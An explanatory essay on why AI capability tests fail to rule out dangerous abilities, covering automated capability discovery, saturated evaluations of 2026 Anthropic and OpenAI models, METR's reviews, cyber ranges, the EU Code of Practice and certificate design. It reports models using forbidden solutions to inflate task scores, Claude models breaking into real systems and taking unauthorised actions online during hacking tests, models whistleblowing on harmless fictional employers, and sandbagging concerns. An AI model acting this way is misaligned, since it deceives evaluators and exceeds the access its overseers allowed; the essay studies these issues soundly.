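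Good–Turing estimates the chance of seeing something new but doesn't identify it. Jones and colleagues can forecast a particular behaviour, but only if someone has already thought of it and written a check that detects it. They also assume that the prompts people send after release resemble the test prompts, and they didn't test against attackers who change tactics. The deployments they simulated were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests.

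A forecast doesn't give developers examples of the behaviour, which they need to see when it happens and what it looks like. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of producing realistic examples of a known rare behaviour, such as swearing or switching language. No earlier training method does better than running the model until it has produced enough examples, then training it on them. For a behaviour that occurs once in a million responses, this takes about a million responses per example.

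### Searching without a list

Language models can write tests much faster than people can. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had models write 154 sets of test questions, and found that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back to them. However, people had chosen the topics for the tests.

Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, let a model choose the topics too. One model, the "scientist", examines another, the "subject", in a loop:

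1. The scientist looks at a random selection of the tasks found so far.
2. It proposes a new type of task and writes the code to run and score it.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and drops it unless it is "interestingly new".
4. The subject attempts the task several times, and the system records a capability if it succeeds consistently or a weakness if it fails consistently.

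With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a 17-clue logic riddle that the researchers couldn't find online. It failed to do three sums in a row, and when it had to reverse a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", it didn't make the replacement. In a survey, people judged 92% of the tasks clear and valid. They mostly agreed with the automatic scoring, but less so on very difficult tasks, where an unexpected ability would be most likely to appear.

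About 20% of proposals were still new at the end of the 5,000 rounds, compared with 27% over the whole run, which suggests that the search was far from finished. The 20% isn't a Good–Turing estimate, because the scientist was deliberately trying to avoid repeats.

Repeated runs gave similar collections of tasks because they used the same model as the scientist, so the similarity doesn't show that the search was complete. When Lu and colleagues replaced the scientist with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and kept GPT-4o as the subject, they got 2,873 new tasks, more than twice as many as before, including tasks on quantum-inspired biology and languages for creatures that navigate by echo. They recommend using several scientists and treat the method as an addition to existing safety tests. They tried it only on text tasks with a single exchange, so their results don't show what a search would find in agents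 that use tools.

Later systems do examine agents. In Anthropic's Petri, released in October 2025, one model holds long simulated conversations with another, with invented users and tools, and a third model scores the transcripts. Anthropic ran it on 14 models and found that some tried to report their fictional employer even for harmless conduct, such as pouring clean water into the sea. People wrote the 111 starting instructions, so the search began from situations someone had already imagined.

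Experts explore differently because they bring equipment and knowledge of their field. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it asked more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. One connected the model to tools for searching the chemical literature, planning syntheses and checking what was for sale, and the model used them to find purchasable alternatives to a known compound. A fixed set of questions put to the model without these tools would have missed this capability.

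Other discoveries come after release, when far more people are trying out the models. Users noticed that models miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues found that adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 already on sale from 18% to 79% on a set of arithmetic problems.

### What an unsuccessful search leaves open

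Discovering a single unlisted capability can show that a requirement list is incomplete, but only if someone judges that the capability matters. Most discovered capabilities don't matter. For example, a regulator has no reason to add riddles with 17 clues to the list. A failed search doesn't show that the list is complete, because the searcher may have been unable to think of the missing item.

Avestimehr and colleagues prove a version of this for automated search. If a generator assigns zero probability to some discovery, and retraining never adds new possibilities, the system won't make that discovery however long it runs. Language models can in principle write almost anything, so the practical limit is what they are likely to write within the budget. Rewarding the system for resembling its earlier successes tightens that limit, because untried alternatives become steadily less likely.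 Avestimehr and colleagues suggest preventing this by keeping part of the generator fixed, or by bringing in people to extend its range.

Checking also becomes harder as a search continues. If one proposal in 1,000 is a real new capability and an automatic judge wrongly accepts 1% of the others, the search will record about ten false discoveries for every true one, and the ratio gets worse as true discoveries become rarer. People have to separate the true from the false, which takes up much of the time automation saved.

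Testers can estimate how many capabilities remain unfound by comparing the results of two searchers, a method ecologists call capture–recapture. Suppose one searcher finds 40 capabilities and another finds 30, with 20 in common. The second found half of the first's 40, so it probably found about half of all the capabilities, and its 30 therefore suggest a total of about 60. Together they have found 50, so about ten are missing. The calculation assumes that the searchers work independently, but if they are models trained on much the same text, they will tend to propose the same tasks and miss the same ones. If they had 28 capabilities in common, the estimated total would be 43 and they would have found 42, so the search would look almost finished even if both had missed the same dozen.

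## Tests meant to rule out dangerous capabilities in 2026

By late 2024, people who tested AI models for companies and governments were talking about an "evals gap". Safety policies tied major decisions to tests that nobody had built yet, or that checked only a few of the ways a model could do harm. One good suite could take a small team several months to build, and stronger models would need more tests and more complex ones. The evaluators thought extra staff and money could close the gap, but they expected companies to make those decisions with whatever tests they had at the time.

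Companies had to make many such decisions in 2026, but some of their tests had become too easy to rule out dangerous capabilities in strong models, and some capabilities had no test at all. Harder tests help with the first problem until models pass them, but they don't help with the second.

### Opus 4.6 and the research tests

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, required stronger safeguards for any model that could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Nobody can run that job as a test, so Anthropic used shorter research tasks and set a threshold score for each. A model that scored below the thresholds presumably couldn't do the job.

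| Task | Line | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up low-level code | 100 times | 190 times (427 with an experimental harness) |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4 times | 34 times |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | Score of 12 | 21 to 22 |
| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error of 5.3 or less | 5.86 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex checks | 90% | 66% |
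| Scaled-down versions of staff research projects | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Anthropic concluded that the tasks could no longer rule out the threshold and planned to drop most of them. Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604 on the last one. Opus 4.6 still narrowly failed an older coding test for a lower level of autonomy, solving an average of 21.24 of 45 problems when passing required 22.5. Some of the high scores may also overstate the model's ability, because it repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of the code-speedup task.

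Crossing the lines didn't show that Opus 4.6 could do a researcher's job. Staff thought it was poor at managing a week of loosely defined work, which makes up much of the job, and at weighing the company's priorities. None of the tasks in the table measures either skill, and the short tasks had become too easy. Anthropic wrote that it might build longer tasks but might also have to depend more on expert judgement.

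The biology results were similar. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to exceed the threshold on all six short tasks in computational biology, and it scored 48% on a hard set of virology questions on which experts averaged 22%. Trials with people were more reassuring. Experts who used the model to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus made an average of 6.6 critical errors out of a possible 18.

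Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 errors would be an important warning. After consulting experts, it lowered that threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to help participants much more to cross it. The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose average was above both thresholds, but it could determine the result for a later model. The trials are also hard to compare because participants had three days with Opus 4.6, four with Opus 4.5 and two with Opus 4.

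For chemical weapons, Anthropic ran no tests of its own and relied on monitoring. Harder biology tests wouldn't fill that gap.

### A survey of sixteen colleagues

With the research tasks saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey asking 16 technical staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its harness and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the other five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

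The company's first Risk Report, also from February, relied on the same survey. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assessed the report in May in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). One of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. The correct result was 15 answers of "unlikely" and one blank.

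The other objections to the survey matter more. The lowest answer staff could choose was a chance of under 50%, so 16 people who each put the chance at 40% would all have chosen it, and the result would have looked reassuring. METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%". The survey's title named the safety level Anthropic was trying to rule out, and the key question came under a heading about capabilities the company didn't expect to see. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure on them. METR also doubted that staff could judge the question well, because its own trials had found that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

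Its reviewers also pointed out that ruling out full automation doesn't rule out the danger, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still chose the direction of the research.

METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It still accepted that the risk was very low, because its own tests had found the model too weak and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. That is good evidence, but much of it didn't exist in February and couldn't have informed a decision made before the release.

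### A new policy and new wording

In the same month, Anthropic adopted version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the new version puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Anthropic publishes that assessment every three to six months in a Risk Report, which covers safeguards as well as capabilities.

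Two documents from February show the change. In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic put the model in a "gray zone" and said its distance from the threshold was unclear. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described the same model as far from able to fully automate research in key fields. The statements are compatible because the card was about replacing one entry-level researcher, while the report was about automating everything a field of research needs. But a regulator who read only the report would have been more reassured, and not because of any new test.

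By August the policy's research threshold had two parts. One was a model that could substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, which is much easier to rule out than one that could replace a single junior employee. The other was automation that doubled the pace of AI progress. The old policy had reserved dramatic acceleration for a second, higher level. The new wording therefore covered the danger METR had raised in May.

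The threshold for novel biological weapons also changed. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), it used to cover models that significantly help attackers, and it now covers only those that functionally replace scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. For instance, the new wording might not cover a model that helped existing experts work much faster. A test suite could then stop covering a required capability even though no one had deleted a test.

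*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog rud.is, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had become too easy, and that the company still rated the risk as low but with noticeably less confidence. Anthropic had built a harder test, CoBench, which asks a model to find the root cause of problems that staff have already solved. The test excludes problems that Mythos Preview solves reliably.

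Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) describes Model 2 as more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its researchers would score about 85%.

CoBench restored some room to measure improvement. But it tests whether a model can find the cause of a known problem, which is only part of research, and doesn't show whether the model can choose which problem to work on. Another replacement test, a long research task, soon became less useful. Earlier models had solved between half and three quarters of it, but Anthropic told METR that Mythos 5.2 nearly saturates it.

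In October METR reviewed a different part of the August report, on harm from models with bad aims. Its best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. For that reasoning to hold, the tests that establish those limits have to be good.

### Measuring the pace of research

The doubling threshold lets Anthropic measure AI's effect on its research instead of guessing it from test tasks. Anthropic mainly uses an index that combines many benchmark scores, comparing how fast the index has risen recently with how fast it rose before. The estimates published in autumn 2026 were close to the threshold.

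| Source | Estimated pace (earlier pace = 1) | Conclusion about the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Below 2 | Not met |
| Private version of the same report | Just under 2 | Plausibly met |
| Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 | – |
| METR's assessment, 5 November | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Plausibly met by July |
| Mythos 5.2 system card, November | 1.88 (1.62 to 2.28) | Not met |
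| Anthropic's share filing, 10 November | – | Met, on the company's expectations |

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two August versions. In the public one, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it still thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speedup might plausibly have exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

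METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of progress as an early warning of progress that feeds on itself and becomes thousands of times faster or more.

On the same day, METR published an 11-week study of Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's main estimate of 1.9 and its finding that AI caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of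 Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster.

Days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and said that using the model had not doubled its overall progress. Mowshowitz objects that 32 of the company's 100 recalculations of the pace showed at least a doubling, so the company couldn't confidently rule one out. That is correct, but the threshold counts only acceleration caused by AI.

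If AI caused three quarters of the increase in pace, the pace due to AI would be 1.66 instead of 1.88, and even the top of the interval would fall from 2.28 to 1.96. If AI caused nearly all of the increase, Mowshowitz's objection stands. The conclusion depends heavily on AI's share, and the public has little evidence for estimating it.

The day after the release, Anthropic announced in the filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. A few months earlier, it had told the public that it hadn't. The policy applies when the company observes or expects enough acceleration, and in the filing, which Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic relied on what it expected from future models.

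Measured pace can't saturate the way a set of short tasks can, as long as the benchmarks in the index keep up, and it reflects whatever AI contributes to research, including abilities nobody listed. But a rule-out test is supposed to give a warning before a model has an effect, and the measured pace rises only once the effect has begun. Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it had sometimes not identified a significant acceleration until after it happened.

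The pace depends on the company as well as the model, because the same model would speed up a laboratory with less computing power by a different amount.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work without a person in any area the company measured.

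Staff using the best internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive, though the pace of progress had only about doubled. Both could be true because experiments still take time and computing power, so such survey answers don't directly measure research speed.

### Hacking tests

Tests of hacking became too easy at about the same time as tests of research. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 solved nearly 100% of Cybench when given 30 attempts at each challenge, and that its testers saw abilities they had expected to appear later. The company wrote that its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had no formal threshold for hacking, but Anthropic added safeguards against misuse.

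OpenAI did have such a threshold. Its framework rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it could automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets from start to finish. Also in February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High. The company had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but its tests could no longer rule it out, so it applied safeguards without waiting for a harder test.

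The UK AI Security Institute built harder tests called cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over the institute's small, weakly defended range. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over a much harder range, which had no deliberately planted way in. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December, the institute reported that both models had taken over the harder range without help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

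The harder range served its purpose by separating GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors. But less than eight months after a model first beat the easy range, two models could beat the hardest one. The December result may somewhat overstate their ability, because a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. The range also had no people defending it, so success there doesn't show that a model could take over a network while a security team tried to stop it. Making the network harder to break into wouldn't test that separate ability.

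Mowshowitz describes ExploitBench, one of the tests for Mythos 5.2, as essentially saturated. On ExploitGym, the model succeeded at 341 of 869 tasks (39%), but some of the tasks are impossible, so the score doesn't show how much room the model has to improve.

Testers also missed a problem that no harder test would have caught. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during hacking tests. A setup error had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. Separately, the UK institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access.

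Mowshowitz writes that models had unintended access in 141,006 runs, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The tests measured whether a model could break into its target, but nobody reliably checked whether it stayed inside the test.

Anthropic responded mainly by changing how it ran its tests. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the company hardened its test environments, temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access, and began monitoring the remaining web-search tests as they ran. In the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, partly because of these incidents.

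### Judgement in place of thresholds

As tests have become less able to rule out dangerous capabilities, companies have relied more on weighing all the evidence together. This is reasonable, since a fixed set of tasks leaves out most of a researcher's job. Anthropic argues that measuring how AI affects the company's real work could be more accurate than another set of tasks, and its assessments also draw on outside experts, trials with people and records of use. Considering all of this should usually give a better estimate of a system's capabilities than checking whether one score is above a threshold.

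Mowshowitz thinks the decisions have mostly been good but calls the method "vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by its overall impression. In *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), published in February, Mowshowitz had already warned that the process was breaking down, while agreeing with that model's release. The objection is strongest when models improve in small steps.

In the bacteriophage exercise with Mythos 5.2, teams did slightly better than with earlier models, and experts again found the results unconvincing. Each new model may look like a modest improvement on the last, so no single release seems to cross the threshold. Anthropic had made the same point in February about biology questions written by an outside group, SecureBio, and declined to use them as strong evidence for ruling out the higher threshold.

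Ruling out a dangerous capability by comparing models can hide a mistake about the stronger model. Anthropic ruled out the research threshold for Claude Sonnet 5 because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated test. This argument is sound and easy to make if Mythos 5 was below the threshold. If it wasn't, Sonnet 5 might not be either, and repeating the comparison would never reveal the mistake. The argument needs at least one strong model whose limits were established another way.

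Developers can apply safeguards as a precaution without first establishing that a model has dangerous capabilities. When Anthropic couldn't clearly rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed its research threshold, it prepared the sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required. OpenAI took the same approach with GPT-5.3-Codex. This is probably the best response to an inconclusive test when the safeguards are ready and affordable.

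Treating a model as High doesn't remove all need for tests, because the developer still has to decide whether it is Critical. This approach also becomes harder when the safeguards for the next level don't exist yet. For automated research, Anthropic plans to log and analyse all critical AI development and attempt unusually ambitious security projects, but Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to completing the full list.

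Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), reads version 3 of the policy as a plan that Anthropic can change at any time and that does little to bind the company. He expects a company to rewrite a threshold if its model crosses it technically but harmlessly, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if the wording doesn't require it. A company with good judgement would behave this way, but so would one that wanted to release its model and found reasons afterwards.

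An outsider can tell these apart more easily if the company says beforehand which result would change its verdict. Anthropic does this with its 85% threshold on CoBench, although it chose the threshold itself and only its staff can run the test.

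## What a certificate can state and how long it holds

Regulators often have to decide what happens to an approval when the approved product changes. European Union law has two sets of rules for this in AI. One covers high-risk systems, meaning those for sensitive uses such as hiring or for regulated products such as medical devices. The other covers the most advanced general-purpose models.

### When EU law requires a new assessment

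A company that sells a high-risk system will have to carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the AI Act's requirements in areas such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. It exempts changes that the company planned and documented at the first assessment, which helps with systems that keep learning after release.

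A company can get an update approved in advance if it can describe how the update will affect performance. The maker of a scanner that adjusts to each hospital's images could probably do that. The developer of a language model could plan to train it further, but couldn't document beforehand which abilities the training would add.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones these requirements for high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows a move from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The regulation rewrites paragraph 3 of Article 43 and leaves paragraph 4 unchanged, but there is little to assess until the requirements apply. Legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay, so the EU had set requirements before it had agreed on ways to test for them.

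If a system was on the market before the deadline, companies can keep selling it without any assessment until they significantly change its design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

These rules apply when the system changes, not when the list grows and the system stays the same. If the invented regulator had worked under Article 43(4), adding network spread to the list in June wouldn't have required anyone to retest an unmodified model. The certificate would still expire eventually. Article 44 limits certificates issued by an outside body to five years for regulated products and four years for the other high-risk uses.

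### The Code of Practice, measure by measure

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. For models that could cause large-scale harm, the main guide is the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025). Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic voiced support and Meta refused to sign, according to CSET (2025), a Georgetown University research centre.

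Four of its measures bear directly on the five conditions for a certificate.

| Measure | What a signatory must do | Conditions it serves |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Assess four specified risks and run a process for finding others | Listing |
| 3.2 | Run state-of-the-art evaluations, including open-ended testing | Testing, measurement, absence and, to some extent, listing |
| 3.5 | Monitor the model after release | Currency and listing |
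| 4.1 | Define risk tiers, at least one of which the model hasn't reached, and leave a safety margin | Absence and currency |

The four risks in Measure 2.1 are weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. To find others, signatories compile possible risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, using sources such as incident reports and information from regulators. They then decide which ones count as systemic. An appendix offers 14 capabilities and ten propensities as possible sources of risk, and describes them as non-exhaustive. (The researchers who found no benchmark questions on several of these used 22 categories.)

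This is better than a fixed list, because signatories have to keep looking. But they also decide which candidate risks to keep, and they can only consider risks that somebody has suggested. The definition of a systemic risk could also shorten the list over time. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so on a literal reading, a danger could stop qualifying once ordinary models posed it too.

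Measure 3.2 includes the only required search of the model itself for unlisted capabilities before release. For listed risks, an appendix requires results that are valid, reproducible and likely to hold outside the test environment. It suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Signatories must try to prevent sandbagging, and must draw out at least as much ability from the model as the relevant attackers could.

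When the risk is misuse, it is sensible to require that testers elicit as much capability from a model as attackers could, but this standard does not suit a model that might act on its own. For such a model, Barnett and Thiergart think nobody yet knows how to justify a claim that testing has elicited its full capabilities.

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. A company can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. Outside users have often found abilities that developers missed, so these evaluations may be the best source of new items for the list, but they provide them only after the model is on sale.

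Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers for each of the four specified risks. At least one tier must be one the model hasn't reached, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to define a higher one. Even then, the tests may be unable to show whether the model has reached the next tier, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.6. Measurable tiers will also be hard to write for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its own approach exploratory.

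The safety margin must allow for capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation and safeguards that fail. Signatories must also consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which is sensible because a company whose past estimates were too low should leave more room. The Code doesn't specify how wide the margin must be. CSET notes that signatories must define their tiers in advance, which makes it harder to adjust their tolerance before a release. CSET thinks this prevents such adjustments, but signatories can revise their frameworks if they explain why in a changelog.

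None of the four measures ensures that the listing condition is met, because they require a search, which can miss things. They also don't guarantee absence for a model acting on its own. An assessor can confirm from the documents that each listed risk has a test, but it is harder to judge whether the test is good.

The Code also lets a signatory skip outside evaluation of a model that it considers at least as safe as an earlier "reference" model. The new model must score no higher on lightweight benchmarks, and there must be no other reason to think it riskier. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or carry out the full assessment. One mistaken judgement could therefore affect several models, and they could stay on sale for months after the company discovered the mistake.

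### Safety cases and declared assumptions

Signatories must also give the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable. This is close to a safety case, the structured argument described earlier. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and engineers have since used them for aircraft, cars and hospitals.

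A safety case makes it easier to see which claims lack support. Feakins et al. sketch one whose main claim is that an AI system won't lead to a catastrophe. It covers two example hazards, help with weapons and deceptive alignment, each with controls during development, at release and afterwards. Their diagram shows that controlling both would support the main claim only if there were no other serious hazards, which is the listing condition again.

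Feakins and colleagues criticise AI researchers for mostly waiting until release to argue that a system is safe, and then basing the argument on tests that found nothing wrong. Aircraft engineers also test engines, but they consider an engine safe mainly because of decisions they made while designing it. Language model developers have less control over what they build, but they have some. If a developer removed virology papers from the training data and the model then fails virology tests, the failure is stronger evidence that it lacks the ability than the test result would be alone, because there was already a reason to expect the ability to be missing.

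Engineers call a safety case that only rubber-stamps a decision "paper safety". The AI safety researcher Greenblatt objects to safety cases on similar grounds and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves collecting evidence throughout a system's life. This answers part of the objection, but a company that has to argue for its own product still has a reason to stop looking for evidence once the argument seems good enough.

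Keeping the argument up to date is also difficult. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes "dynamic" safety cases, which take in new evidence as it arrives. They would need software that revises the argument whenever the system's behaviour changes, and agreement on which data to trust. Neither exists yet at the scale of the largest models.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish a simpler document, a list of justified assumptions that outside experts would review. It would include the three assumptions about existing models described earlier, and seven more for developers who use current tests to make forecasts about future models.

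Some of the seven look achievable to them, such as tracking everything that improves models, including data and algorithms as well as computing power, but others don't. For example, developers often assume that a model will show some easier ability before it acquires the dangerous one. A model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door, but researchers can't rigorously justify that kind of assumption in general.

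Barnett and Thiergart would let developers continue work on a high-risk system only if the assumptions very probably hold. Since they also think that nobody can justify the assumptions about autonomous systems, their rule would prevent developers from using evaluations alone to clear a model that might be dangerous by itself. This follows from taking the assumptions seriously, though developers may see it as a reason to reject the rule. A developer could still argue that a model is safe for some reason other than inability, such as close monitoring of everything it does.

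The Code adopts part of the proposal. Signatories must explain their assumptions about how people will use the model and list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. But the full reports go to the AI Office, and signatories publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. CSET criticises this as too little for public scrutiny.

### Four certificates for one model

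Suppose a developer finishes testing a small model called Heron 1.0 on 30 June. The regulator's list of 1 June names the four capabilities from the earlier example, including spreading across a network. Heron failed the tests for all four. The developer could write any of these certificates, which run from the strongest claim to the weakest:

1. Completeness: "No dangerous capability is missing from our list, and we adequately tested Heron 1.0 for every one."
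2. List: "We adequately tested Heron 1.0 for all four capabilities on the regulator's list of 1 June."
3. Findings: "Between 5 and 30 June, we found none of the four capabilities listed on 1 June in Heron 1.0. We used a version without safety training, trained it further on 5,000 published exploits, gave it a command line and a harness that preserves its reasoning, and made 300 attempts at each task."
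4. Process: "We followed version 3 of our testing procedure for Heron 1.0, and an outside auditor checked the records."

The word "adequately" makes the list certificate stronger than the findings certificate. By using it, the developer vouches that the tests measure the right things and would have revealed the capabilities. In the findings certificate, the developer reports only what the testers did and saw.

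| Certificate | What would show that it was false | What should end it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | One dangerous capability that the list left out, or a poor test of one that it included | Anything that could create a new danger |
| List | A missing test, a test that measures something else, or an ability that adequate testing would have found | A new version of Heron or of the list, or a much better way of eliciting abilities |
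| Findings | A success that the testers scored as a failure, a broken harness, or less elicitation than the certificate describes | The same events, new tools for Heron's users, or publication of its weights |
| Process | A skipped step or a false record | A new version of Heron or of the procedure |

If an outside tester builds a better harness in September and Heron uses it to spread across a test network, the completeness certificate was false. The list certificate was false only if adequate testers would have tried something like that harness in June, so the developer should have defined "adequate", for instance as "enough to match a criminal using commercial tools".

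The findings certificate is still true, because the June testers saw what they reported, but it should end immediately. The process certificate is also true, and would be true even if Heron had caused serious harm.

Suppose instead that Heron finds a mathematical weakness in a widely used encryption algorithm. The completeness certificate was false, but the other three are still true. None of the ending events in their rows has happened, because neither the model nor the list has changed. These certificates therefore need one more ending condition, a credible report of a dangerous capability outside the list, in this model or a similar one.

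A developer can't responsibly certify that its tests have fully covered an AI system's capabilities, because no number of tests would confirm that. No one can list in advance every event that should void such a certificate, because some of those events involve dangers nobody has thought of.

The findings certificate is the most useful of the other three, because another tester can repeat the work and a reader can judge how hard the developer tried. In Heron's case, 300 independent failures at a task put the success rate with that harness below about 1%, and the certificate should include that bound. A developer with good grounds can add the list certificate. The process certificate is worth having only alongside one of the others.

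### When a certificate should end

The Code has the most developed ending conditions of these rules. Signatories must update their report when they have reasonable grounds to think its justification has been seriously weakened. The Code's examples include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new uses, serious incidents or near misses (including those involving similar models), and better evaluation methods. If a signatory changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

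These triggers cover most of the ways a certificate can go out of date, including a better harness or an incident at another company. The examples don't include a regulator adding a capability to its list. That might count as a sign that the earlier assessment was inaccurate, but a certificate should explicitly name it as a trigger.

Signatories must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed. This exemption is limited, because a developer can't know that a model's measured abilities are unchanged without testing it again with current methods. Signatories must also reassess their whole framework at least every 12 months, which is a long time in hacking, given how quickly models outgrew the UK AI Security Institute's test networks.

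A single expiry date suits some claims better than others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends rechecking each claim as often as what it describes changes. Claims about how users behave or how the company has configured a system would need continuous automatic monitoring, while others could wait for the next audit. For Heron, the developer might monitor use of the model every day, rerun the four tests whenever a much better harness appeared, and review the list every six months.

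Someone also has to notice the event that ends a certificate. The developer is usually the first to see it and has the most to lose from reporting it. The developer may also miss such an event, as Anthropic did when its models had unintended internet access in thousands of test runs. Outside testers and the regulator should therefore be able to suspend a certificate, and the developer should then have to show why it should continue.

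A model whose weights are public stays available after its certificate ends. Before publishing weights, the developer would need a findings certificate with a much wider margin, since the claim has to hold for every harness that people build later.

### Narrow certificates and broad readings

Many readers will see "certified" and think "safe", whatever the certificate says about lists and dates. This is a serious objection, and specialists make similar mistakes. In 2025 CSET told readers that following the Code brings a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators will assume a signatory complies with the AI Act. The European Union stated in the introduction to its 2026 law that codes of practice don't grant this presumption. The Code already included a warning that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance.

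Barnett and Thiergart also warn that evaluations could give a false sense of security. They argue that without justified assumptions, nobody should draw conclusions about a model beyond the specific tests. A findings certificate contains no such conclusions, but its readers may still draw them.

Refusing to issue narrow certificates wouldn't solve the problem, because companies would still release models and describe their safety in their own words, and readers would have less to check those descriptions against. It would be better to put the limits in the certificate's main sentence, since a footnote is easy to drop. Heron's findings certificate does this, so nobody can quote the result without the date and the list.

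Regulators can also limit the damage from a misread certificate by deciding what each certificate allows. If a findings certificate permits a company to offer a model through its own website for six months, but not to publish the weights, an official who mistakes it for proof of safety still can't approve more than that. The process certificate should not permit anything on its own, because it is the easiest to obtain and could remain true even after a disaster.

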